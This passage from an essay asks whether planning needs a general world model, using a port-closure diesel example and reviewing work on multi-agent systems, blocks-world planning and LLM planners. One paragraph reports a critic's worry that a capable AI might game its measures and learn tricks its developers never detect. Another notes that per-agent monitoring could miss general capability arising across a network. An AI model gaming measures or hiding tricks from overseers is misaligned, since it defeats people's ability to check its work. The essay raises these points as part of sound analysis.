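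Finally, the options may be too hard to judge. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman recall that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero greatly raised the standard of computer chess, presumably because the human would now be superfluous. In strategy, unlike in chess, the rules don't fix the goal, so a minister still has something to contribute, but she may be unable to tell whether a plan will achieve what she wants.

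Barak and Edelman are fairly hopeful that people can check plans they could not have devised, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. But they also describe strategies with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that is sound only because of a huge tree of moves and replies. A minister would have to accept such a plan on trust, and may trust the wrong advisers. Drexler himself expects that if AI advisers compete for clients, the most appealing advice will often be harmful.

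### Breadth spread over a network

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general capability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which is general alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". Agents would pass each task to whichever member had the right skill or tool, and would divide or reformulate tasks that no member could do. On this view, only the group as a whole has general knowledge and a general planner. Each member's goals could be narrow, though Tomašev and colleagues add that a group, like a corporation, may have aims distinct from those of its members.

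Such a group might use prices, instead of the integrator, to combine information that no member understands. For example, the freight router and the grid scheduler might both have to buy diesel. When the port closes, sellers raise the price, and the router drops its least valuable journeys without receiving any information about ports or generators.

But a price only helps if somebody trades the thing that has become scarce. In the original example, the diesel sat in a reserve that the grid scheduler had already claimed, so no price would have risen. The army doesn't bid for its reservists either. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents for the harm they do to others, for example a fee for filling a shared database with redundant text. To set such a fee, the designer must already know about the harm, so the problem of listing what matters remains.

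Another reason to doubt that patchwork AGI supports narrow tools is that its members may not be narrow. "Sub-AGI" means only that an agent can't do everything that people can. Tomašev and colleagues note that the members may be copies of one base model, in which case each might know about trucks, law and medicine and differ from the others mainly in its instructions and tools. They also think the change to general capability could be sudden if somebody introduced a smarter orchestrator that distributed tasks better, which would suggest that the integrator matters a great deal even in a network.

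It would also be hard to know when a network had become general. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, accepts that general capability may belong to the network rather than to any agent in it. It says its design couldn't detect this, because it monitors single agents and pairs but doesn't analyse the whole network. A government that bought only narrow tools, and tested each one, could therefore end up with a general planner without noticing.

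### Acting and correcting

A planner that reacts to what happens may need to predict much less. Rodney Brooks defended this idea for robots. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, describes Brooks's position that a set of carefully tuned control systems, connected in simple and often ad hoc ways, can do most of what seems to require knowledge of the world. Engineers add new behaviours to old ones, and neither they nor the robot needs a detailed description of its surroundings. Such a system has no broad knowledge, no planner in the usual sense and no goals beyond those built into its reactions. The theorem about agents with many goals doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't apply to agents that aim only at the next step.

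In the port example, a simple reactive rule can make the diesel last the necessary ten days. On the earlier figures (400,000 litres, with trucks burning 40,000 a day and generators 15,000), the stock would otherwise run out after about a week. If the depot halves the trucks' ration when the stock falls to half, and again when it falls to a quarter, the first cut comes on the fourth day and the second on the seventh, and the generators keep running until the middle of the eleventh. The rule contains no information about ports, hospitals or the length of the closure.

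The depot's rule does, however, depend on a fuel gauge that somebody has connected to the trucks. A missing gauge is the same problem as the missing field in the router's interface. Kirsh contrasts Brooks's view with that of Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who argued that a machine should store much of its knowledge as explicit statements because it can use them for purposes its designer didn't foresee. For example, a machine could use the statement "trucks burn diesel" to help with a shortage, a fire or a tax, while the depot's rule can only ration trucks.

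Kirsh explains this flexibility through concepts. Someone who understands that a pen is on a desk can also think of the pen somewhere else, or of something else on the desk. Similarly, a system with a concept of burning diesel could apply it to ships or tractors the first time they mattered. Kirsh credits Brooks with exposing a question that AI researchers had largely ignored, which is why intelligence should require concepts at all, and he doesn't claim that this argument refutes Brooks. He treats how much of a skill engineers can build in beforehand as an empirical question. For familiar tasks, they may be able to build in nearly all of it. Open-ended planning is the hardest case for this approach because it depends on combinations that nobody prepared for.

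### Whether long-range planning is worth much

Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, because the world is close to chaotic. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens, until a rule of thumb does as well. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. People with AI engineers and advisers could then compete with an AI that made its own long-term strategy. On this view, short-term systems may have broad knowledge, but people keep control of long-term goals and planning.

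As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw cognitive ability were decisive for long-range strategy, companies would choose their leaders from the top of the range.

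This evidence is weak. A critic in the online discussion of the essay replied that companies choose executives imperfectly, that experience matters too, and that the executives were still well above average. Another reader added that all humans may be close together on the scale of possible planning ability, so differences among them reveal little about a much more capable machine. One of the essay's authors conceded that a jump at some far higher level was possible, but saw no evidence for it.

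Even if the argument about horizons is right, it doesn't establish how broad a planner's knowledge must be. In the diesel example, the fuel runs out within days, and anyone who compares the two consumption figures can predict it. The hard part is connecting freight with electricity, which doesn't require looking far ahead. The critic also pointed out that language models learn a fair amount about long-term developments although they are trained to predict the next word, so training on a short-term task doesn't necessarily limit a model to short-term knowledge.

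Barak and Edelman would have an AI adviser justify each decision by its effect on a measure that people understand, such as revenue or market share. This makes advice easier to check, but the approach depends on the choice of measure. If the minister's measure is tonnes delivered per day, the truck plan looks better every day until the fuel runs out. Some worthwhile plans also show no measurable progress for years. A commenter on the essay cited Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

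The critic mainly worried that a capable system might learn to improve the measurements instead of the results. If developers then penalised every trick they eventually discovered, they might train the system to use only tricks they would never discover, which would give it a long-term goal that nobody intended. A defender answered that hiding tricks this perfectly would be very difficult, and that companies would act once the losses affected them.

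### Errors that feedback cannot undo

Correction works only if an error shows up while there is still time to repair it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of a serious mistake. If officials catch and repair nine mistakes in ten, the plan has about a 90% chance of ending without an unrepaired one. If no mistake can be repaired, the chance is about 36%, even if feedback is just as frequent.

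Barak and Edelman use a similar calculation to explain why machines have trouble learning long-range strategy. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, fewer than one attempt in a hundred gets through 100 steps. AlphaZero could learn chess partly because a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return the real world to an earlier state. Barak and Edelman meant this as a limit on AI planners, but it also applies to anyone who relies on trial and error.

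The depot's rule fails for the same reason if the facts change slightly. Suppose a neighbouring country will sell a month's supply of diesel, but only to buyers who order on the first day. The gauge reads full that day, so the rule doesn't call for an order. By the time the stock falls to half on the fourth day, the offer has expired. To order in time, somebody has to predict the shortage, which requires knowing how the port, the trucks and the generators are connected.

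A planner can reduce the need for prediction by holding reserves and preferring steps that it can reverse. For example, the government could forbid using the generators' fuel for the trucks until someone has reviewed the whole plan. That takes less knowledge than forecasting every consequence. But the planner still has to recognise which steps are irreversible, which may not be obvious in a new situation. Sending the trucks out on the first morning uses fuel that can't be recovered, which a planner might overlook because the drivers can turn round.

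## When a plan can be split into parts that are solved separately

In the port example, the plan fails because nobody wrote down that trucks and generators burn the same diesel. Suppose somebody now writes this down, along with every other stock, action and effect that matters. The staff still have to find a good plan. Whether they can divide that work among separate tools depends on how much the parts of the plan affect each other, which is called coupling. For example, the best truck schedule may change with the power-grid plan. AI researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, often with puzzles small enough to solve by hand.

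### The Sussman anomaly

The best known of these puzzles is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman first described. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. A planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The planner has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", so a planner might try to achieve one and then the other. If it starts with A on B, it needs five moves:

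1. Move C to the table, which frees A.
2. Move A onto B. The first subgoal is complete.
3. Move A back to the table, because B can't move while A is on it.
4. Move B onto C. The second subgoal is complete, but the first no longer holds.
5. Move A onto B again.

Starting with B on C is worse. B goes onto C in one move, but C is still on A, leaving A at the bottom of a pile of three. To put A on B, the planner must first take off B, which undoes the first subgoal, and then C. After putting A on B, it has to take A off, put B on C and put A back on B, for a total of seven moves.

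The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve the subgoal "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C". Two specialists who each handled one subgoal from start to finish couldn't produce this plan. This is true even though the puzzle has only 13 possible arrangements and neither subgoal takes more than two moves by itself.

Tate (1975) explains that STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson's early planner, relied on the assumption that it could achieve goals one after another, which Sussman called a linear assumption. If this failed, STRIPS could reverse the order of the goals or achieve one a second time, so it could still solve some problems of this type, but with wasted moves. According to Nau (1993), the puzzle drew so much interest mainly because of the quality of the plans that earlier planners could find. Extra moves do little harm in the blocks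 world, but if each move were a truck journey, the five-move plan would waste fuel on two journeys that cancel each other out.

Interactions like this one don't necessarily make a problem hard. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But they traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. For example, if A is on C, B is on D, and A and B have to swap places, neither can go straight to its new position, so the planner has to put one aside. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to work out which few blocks to put aside. Without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step procedure finds the shortest plan, even if the subgoals interact as they do in Sussman's puzzle.

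### Serializable subgoals

In 1987 the AI researcher Richard Korf called a set of subgoals *serializable* if there is an order in which a planner can always achieve them one by one without undoing any. Placing the pieces of a Rubik's Cube one at a time usually doesn't meet this definition, because a solver has to disturb finished pieces to place later ones. The subgoals in Sussman's puzzle aren't serializable either. Once A is on B, the planner can't move B without undoing that subgoal, and the quickest way to put B on C leaves A underneath both blocks.

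Whether subgoals are separable also depends on how much each partial plan commits to. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of slides on planning, calls two subgoals *trivially serializable* for a type of plan if every plan of that type for one subgoal extends to a plan for both. A planner that commits to moving B onto C first can't extend its plan without undoing that move. If it commits only to moving B onto C at some point, it can add "C to the table" before that move and "A onto B" after it, which gives the three-move plan. Partial-order planners, which leave the order open in this way, avoid some bad commitments but have to do more work to keep track of unfinished plans.

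This matters for interface design. If the freight router returns a finished timetable, an integrator can do little except accept or reject it. If the router returns a list of journeys, with the fuel each one needs and the latest time it can start, the integrator can rearrange them around the grid scheduler's plan. Both interfaces are fixed, but the second makes the router's output much easier to combine with the output of other tools.

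In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner tested how much of the difficulty of planning comes from combining goals. They took standard benchmark problems from 37 domains and split each problem with several goals into single-goal problems, which gave 37,921 in total. Their search method tries every available action, without using the goal as a guide, and discards any resulting state that contains nothing new. At first "new" means a single fact that was never true before, then a new pair of facts, and so on. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ states, but a search for new facts and pairs keeps only about 5,000.

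On average across the domains, 88% of the single goals needed at most pairs. The method solved 34,627 of the problems, while an ordinary search that discards only exact repeats solved 8,762. Lipovetzky and Geffner conclude that when one of these benchmarks is hard, it is usually because it has several goals at once.

They then built a planner that adds one goal at a time and keeps the ones it has already achieved. This worked well in many domains. In a warehouse domain, for example, it solved 21 of 22 problems, while a standard planner that estimates its distance from the goal solved 11. But the new planner can reach a state from which it can't achieve the remaining goals. It solved none of the 20 problems in NoMystery, where a truck delivers packages with limited fuel, even though each delivery on its own had been easy by the same measure. The standard planner solved six. A delivery that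 is feasible by itself can use fuel that later deliveries need, much as the truck plan in the port example uses the generators' diesel.

### How interaction adds to the cost

Planning can be extremely hard even when the problem is fully stated. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS-style problem has any plan at all is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One difficulty is that a problem with a short description may have a very long solution. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Bylander's result applies to every planner, including one with a general world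 model. Any planner therefore depends on finding structure that makes its particular problem easier than the worst case.

One such structure is a division into loosely connected parts. In *factored planning*, a program divides a problem, plans for each part and makes the resulting plans consistent. For problems divided among several agents, Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak proved in 2008 that computing time has to grow exponentially only with how densely the agents are connected and how many of its actions each agent must coordinate with others. It grows much more slowly with the number of agents or the length of their plans. This result makes Simon's idea of near-decomposability more precise.

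Suppose each of the four tools in the port example has 10 options. An integrator that considers the tools jointly must compare 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 plans. If the tools don't affect each other, each can pick its own best option, and together they examine only 40 options.

Now suppose they share diesel, and the integrator can set the trucks' daily ration at one of five levels, from 0 to 40,000 litres in steps of 10,000. For each level, every tool finds its best option, and the integrator adds up the results and chooses the best level. That takes 40 × 5 = 200 evaluations. With k shared quantities, the tools must solve their parts for every combination of levels, which takes 40 × 5^k evaluations. The last column shows the same count with nine levels.

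| Shared quantities (k) | Separate solving, 5 levels | Separate solving, 9 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 200 | 360 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,240 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 29,160 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 262,440 |

With five levels for each shared quantity, solving the parts separately takes more computation than joint search once there are four shared quantities, or three with nine levels. But coarser levels give worse plans. On the earlier figures, the trucks should get 25,000 litres a day. If the ration is set in steps of 10,000, the best safe choice is 20,000, which leaves 5,000 litres a day unused.

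Splitting a plan becomes more useful as the number of tools grows. Ten tools with 10 options each have 10 billion joint plans, and solving for each tool separately takes less computation than searching all of them if there are fewer than 12 shared quantities with five levels each.

The number of evaluations depends on which tools share each quantity, as well as on how many quantities there are. Suppose the grid scheduler shares only diesel with the router, the router shares only the volume of delivered goods with the price forecaster, and the forecaster shares only a price cap with the legal checker. The tools then form a chain, and each needs to account only for the quantities that affect it. The two tools at the ends need 10 × 5 = 50 evaluations each, and the two in the middle need 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 each. The total is 600 instead of 5,000, plus 55 additions to combine the results along the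 chain. If all three quantities affected all four tools, there would be no saving.

Designers can also combine strongly connected parts into one tool. A tool that plans trucks and generators together must consider 100 combinations, but separate tools no longer have to exchange information about diesel. If a crisis makes every part strongly connected to the others, combining them eventually produces a single planner.

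Such a planner could still be narrow. Once the port problem is fully stated, a short program can try all 10,000 plans using only the information in that statement. Strong coupling is therefore a reason to use one planner instead of several, and perhaps a lot of computing power, but not by itself a reason to use a general world model. Broad knowledge could still help if there were too many plans to search, because experience with other problems might suggest which plans to try first. That would support the claim that planning requires a general world model to keep the search manageable, but not the claim that it logically requires one.

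### A million steps without a mistake

Even a plan whose parts hardly interact can fail if it has many steps, because small risks of error add up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame this by splitting the task into very small parts. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi using gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model that does no extended reasoning before it answers.

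Each call to the model produced one move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and had to return the next move and the resulting position in an exact format. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It kept collecting answers until one had appeared three more times than any other.

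Voting makes a large difference. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is:

P(success) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

Here k is the number of votes by which an answer must lead to win. Suppose the model makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw in shorter answers. Without voting, it has a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 moves and practically no chance of finishing. With k = 2, its chance of finishing is 35%, and with k = 3 it is 99.9%.

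Small steps also keep the cost of voting down, because two long answers rarely match when either may contain a mistake somewhere. By the paper's formulas, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same error rate.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which wasn't quite true. The model repeatedly made mistakes on a few positions, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Removing long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared mistakes.

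The experiment shows that a very long plan can be carried out through a fixed interface, as long as a short message contains everything the next step depends on. But it doesn't show that the system could have found the plan. The subgoals of Towers of Hanoi interact strongly, because the player has to move small disks away from the final peg many times to make room for larger ones. The prompt supplied a strategy that handles this, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues call finding such a strategy *insight* and carrying it out *execution*, and they tested only execution. They report that this is the strategy language models suggest most often when given none, but the puzzle is famous, so the models may have learned the strategy from their training data.

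In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let the models find the division too. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for joining the answers, and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the tested multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a textbook division into smaller products, so the task is still far from strategy. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

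### Where teams of agents help and where they hurt

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on less artificial tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total text budget.

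There were four types of team. In an *independent* team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a *decentralized* team they debated, and in a *centralized* team an orchestrator assigned and checked their work. A *hybrid* team had an orchestrator, but the agents could also talk to each other. The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
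|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

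On average, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse), but they did 81% better in financial analysis and 70% worse in Minecraft planning. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the tasks divide. In the financial task, one agent can read the news, another can read company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other. In Minecraft, the agent makes objects from materials according to recipes. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe research, the inventory check and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs took almost no work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

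This is plausible, but Kim and colleagues judged how well the tasks divide partly by examining the runs afterwards. Their complexity score is nearly the same for financial analysis (0.41) and Minecraft (0.42), so it wouldn't have predicted the difference. The Minecraft loss also partly reflects an obviously poor division of the task, and a better division or a larger budget might have reduced it.

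They also found that teams seldom helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. If that is right, better models should make teams less useful on any given task. The office tasks are a small exception, since one type of team helped there even though the single agent already scored 63%. The term for this effect in their statistical model also isn't reliably different from zero once they account for all 260 results coming from just six benchmarks. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones they tested, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

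Coordination effort rose quickly with team size. From a curve fitted to their data, Kim and colleagues estimate that a single agent would need about seven rounds of work, six agents about 69, and ten agents about 157. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams that build web applications and found that each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total and the amount per agent rose. The best size evidently depends on the task, but in both studies the effort of keeping agents in agreement eventually outweighed the benefit of adding more.

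### What gets lost between the parts

Kim and colleagues' results on orchestrators are more relevant to the integrator. They measured how often agents failed to use a fact they had already established and now needed. This happened in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. So a component that has access to every agent's work can catch omissions the others miss.

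The orchestrator didn't have to be the strongest member of the team. In the web research task, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator also did better than a strong one when both had strong workers (42% against 32%). This gives some support to Drexler's view that coordinating work takes less knowledge than doing it. However, the result comes from one benchmark. In a broader set of mixed teams, the centralized ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The weak orchestrators were also still general language models that could read any message a worker sent.

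Agents that can send each other any message can still fail to pass on the right information. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. They found that teams often did little better than single agents, and sorted the failures into 14 types. In one example, an agent knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor, which then couldn't log in. Unlike the grid scheduler in the port example, this agent could have reported the missing fact in an ordinary sentence.

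*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites one analysis in which about 42% of these failures came from poorly specified roles or stopping rules and about 37% from misalignment between agents. It adds that better instructions or message formats weren't enough to fix the problems, which needed deeper changes to the systems' structure.

Discussion can also make agents drop information they already have. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed team runs on tasks including medicine, finance and coding. Many failures appeared only after the agents saw each other's answers, when they agreed too early, ignored dissent or gave up a correct minority answer. If the grid scheduler alone objected that there wasn't enough diesel, such a team might outvote it. Meyerson and colleagues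 avoided the problem by collecting votes from agents that never saw each other's answers. That works when each agent can find the one right answer from the same information, but not when only one agent has the decisive fact. Pitre and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how often discussion corrects mistakes.

### General models in narrow roles

All these experiments with agents use general language models as components. An agent whose only job is to read company filings still has knowledge of law, accounting and current affairs, and it can understand an instruction nobody anticipated. The experiments therefore test the division of tasks much more directly than they test narrow tools.

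This limits the evidence more for some tasks than for others. In Towers of Hanoi, each call applied a simple rule to three lists of numbers. A few lines of code could do the same, so the model's wider knowledge wasn't necessary, and the finding about long chains of small steps should carry over to narrow tools. In financial analysis, the workers had to decide what to search for, recognise what mattered in a long document and summarise it for an orchestrator that had no fixed form to fill in. The large improvement there is evidence that several general agents can usefully share a task, but we can infer little from it about how narrow programs would perform.

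Narrow tools would also fail differently from the agents that Cemri and colleagues studied. A freight router wouldn't misunderstand its role or abandon a correct answer because three other tools gave different ones, and a fixed interface could require it to report its fuel use every time. But narrow tools would be even less likely than those agents to detect that a fact was missing.

Classical planners provide better evidence that narrow components can plan. Lipovetzky and Geffner's search handles many warehouse and elevator problems well, even though it relies entirely on the problem statement for information about them. It struggles when goals compete for limited resources.

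To test the integrator directly, researchers could give the same router, forecaster, scheduler and legal checker to a simple search program and to a general language model, then vary how many quantities the tools share. If the problem statement is complete, the search program might well do as well or better, since it can compare 10,000 plans without dropping any. None of these experiments compared the two systems this way.

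## Who states the problem when the situation is new

A search program can compare 10,000 plans for the port without losing track of any, but only after somebody has written down what a plan can contain. Classical planners, which look for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, all depend on such a description. In familiar work, an engineer writes it once and people use it for years. When a country's main port closes overnight, somebody has to write a new description or notice which lines of the old one are no longer true. So part of the dispute over the integrator is about who or what writes or corrects this description, and how much knowledge that takes.

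### What the description has to contain

Many planners read descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that uses two files. The *domain file* gives the types of object, their possible properties, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects. The *task file* gives the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a "drive" action, which moves a truck from one city to a connected city and changes only the truck's location.

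With this definition, a planner will treat fuel as unlimited. Before any planner can take the diesel in the port example into account, somebody has to add at least the following:

1. A quantity, the national diesel reserve, which starts at 400,000 litres.
2. A precondition for "drive", that enough diesel remains, and an effect, that the journey reduces it.
3. The same precondition and effect for "run generator", drawing on the *same* quantity.
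4. The fact that no tanker will refill the reserve while the port is shut.
5. The goal that the hospitals still have power on the tenth day.

Each line is easy to write, but some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. The table uses the earlier figures, in which trucks burn 40,000 litres a day and generators burn 15,000.

| The writer's mistake | What the planner returns |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the starting stock of diesel | No plan |
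| Leaves out a road to the border | A slower plan, or none |
| Leaves out the trucks' fuel use | A full truck schedule, apparently with 250,000 litres to spare |
| Gives trucks and generators a separate stock of 400,000 litres each | A full truck schedule and a full power plan |
| Leaves in a tanker due on day six with 200,000 litres | A full truck schedule and a full power plan |

After the first two mistakes, somebody will probably look for an error, because the planner has failed or done badly. After the other three, the planner returns a plan that is correct according to the description it was given, but the diesel runs out on the eighth day. People generally notice when they have left out something that helps, because the problem becomes harder, but leaving out a cost or a limit makes the problem easier and the plan look better than it should. A sudden crisis tends to make people leave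 out costs and limits, because things that nobody had to count become scarce.

### Translating a request into a planning language

Once language models could write formal notation, researchers tried using them to turn ordinary text into the planner's input. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated a problem from English into the task file. A classical planner then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the result back into English.

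Liu and colleagues tested this on seven robot domains with 20 problems each. In the blocks world, GPT-4 alone found a shortest plan for 15% of the problems, while the combined system did so for 90%. In a domain where robots carry objects between rooms, the figures were 35% and 95%. Without a worked example from the same domain for GPT-4 to follow, the combined system solved none of the problems.

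The system also needed a human expert to write the domain file, which lists all the actions and their effects. Writing that file is the step that causes trouble in the port example. GPT-4 only had to describe the particular situation in the vocabulary the expert had already defined.

Even there, GPT-4 made mistakes, and most of the system's failures came from faulty task files, such as ones that left out a starting condition. In a domain where robots paint patterns on floor tiles, GPT-4 left out the connections between neighbouring tiles, and the system solved none of the 20 problems. Such an omission is easy to detect because it makes the problem unsolvable. Leaving out a limit on what a robot can do is more dangerous, but GPT-4 had much less chance to do so because the expert's file already contained those rules.

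Later models can take over some of the expert's work. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 language models and found that some could write actions to complete a domain file. This is a step towards writing the whole description, but an incomplete file contains strong hints about what is missing. If a file has a property "fuel level" and an action "refuel", it obviously needs an action that uses fuel. A file written for normal times, when the port is open, may not mention fuel at all, so a model would not get that hint.

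### Proposing plans for critics to check

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) thought that using a language model only as a translator wasted most of its knowledge. They distinguished knowing about a domain from assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They argued that a language model could produce a convincing wedding plan with conflicts that nobody would notice unless somebody tried to carry it out. On formal planning problems, where a program can check the answer, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked.

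Their design lets the model guess and leaves the checking to other programs:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes or whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences.
3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
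4. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept the plan.

With VAL, a standard PDDL plan checker, as the critic, the model solved 82% of blocks-world problems within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of problems in a version of the blocks world where everything had a misleading name.

An accepted plan is correct only according to the critic's model of the domain. If the definition of "drive" omits fuel, VAL will approve the truck schedule. Kambhampati and colleagues rely on people to get this model right. Experts write it only "once per domain", with the language model's help, and users complete the description of each problem. This saves a lot of work if a domain includes thousands of problems. But a port closure effectively creates a new domain with a single urgent problem, so the experts would have to write the domain model during the crisis.

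One result from their work on travel planning is more encouraging. With light human supervision, the language model could list the types of critic that a travel plan needs, such as one for the budget and one for the variety of attractions. In the port example, someone would ask a model what could go wrong with a truck schedule before anyone writes a checker. A model with broad knowledge might well answer that the trucks could run out of fuel. The broad knowledge would then be in a component that neither writes nor chooses the plan. However, the model was probably trained on thousands of accounts of trips that went wrong, and far fewer people have written about closed ports.

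Kambhampati and colleagues compare their design to mission planning at NASA, where human and automated reviewers can each sign off on a plan only from their own point of view. The comparison suits the port quite well, since no ministry can certify the whole plan either. But NASA's reviewers include people, who can object on grounds that nobody put on a checklist.

### Frontier models against classical planners

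Language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues compared several of them with leading classical planners on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world. Each model received the domain and task files and had to write a whole plan without tools, which the validator VAL then checked. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task.

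They also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. A classical planner performs exactly the same on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had tried something similar with the blocks world, for example by renaming "unstack" as "feast", and concluded that the models' occasional successes probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning. The table shows how many tasks some of the systems solved in the newer test.

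| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Newer models have appeared, so these results probably understate what language models can do now. But performance varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains where the same few actions repeat many times. In Rovers, a resource-management domain, it solved only 16 tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA, an older classical planner.

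Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have recognised some of the puzzles despite the random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including the blocks world and Sokoban. But its success doesn't seem to have depended on this, because the random names did not hurt it more in the four domains it never identified. It solved seven fewer tasks in those domains (down from 141 to 134) and seven fewer in the ones it recognised (down from 104 to 97).

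The test with random names helps answer the question about world models because it removes most of the information that broad knowledge could supply. Knowing a lot about trucks doesn't help a system when the file calls a truck "xk7q". The best model solved only about 6% fewer tasks with random names, so knowledge of the subject seems to add little to the search for a plan once the problem is fully stated. Classical planners also need far less computing power, typically solving tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

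Every system in these experiments received files that already stated the problem, so the experiments do not test who can state it. They also left out numerical quantities and time, and counted any valid plan as a success. The port's plan has to account for litres of diesel per day, and it has to be good rather than just valid. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining language models, which can handle incomplete descriptions and unfamiliar domains, with classical planners, which are fast and offer guarantees. In such a system, the language model would use its broad knowledge to write the description, and a narrow program could do the planning.

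### Games with a complete list of moves

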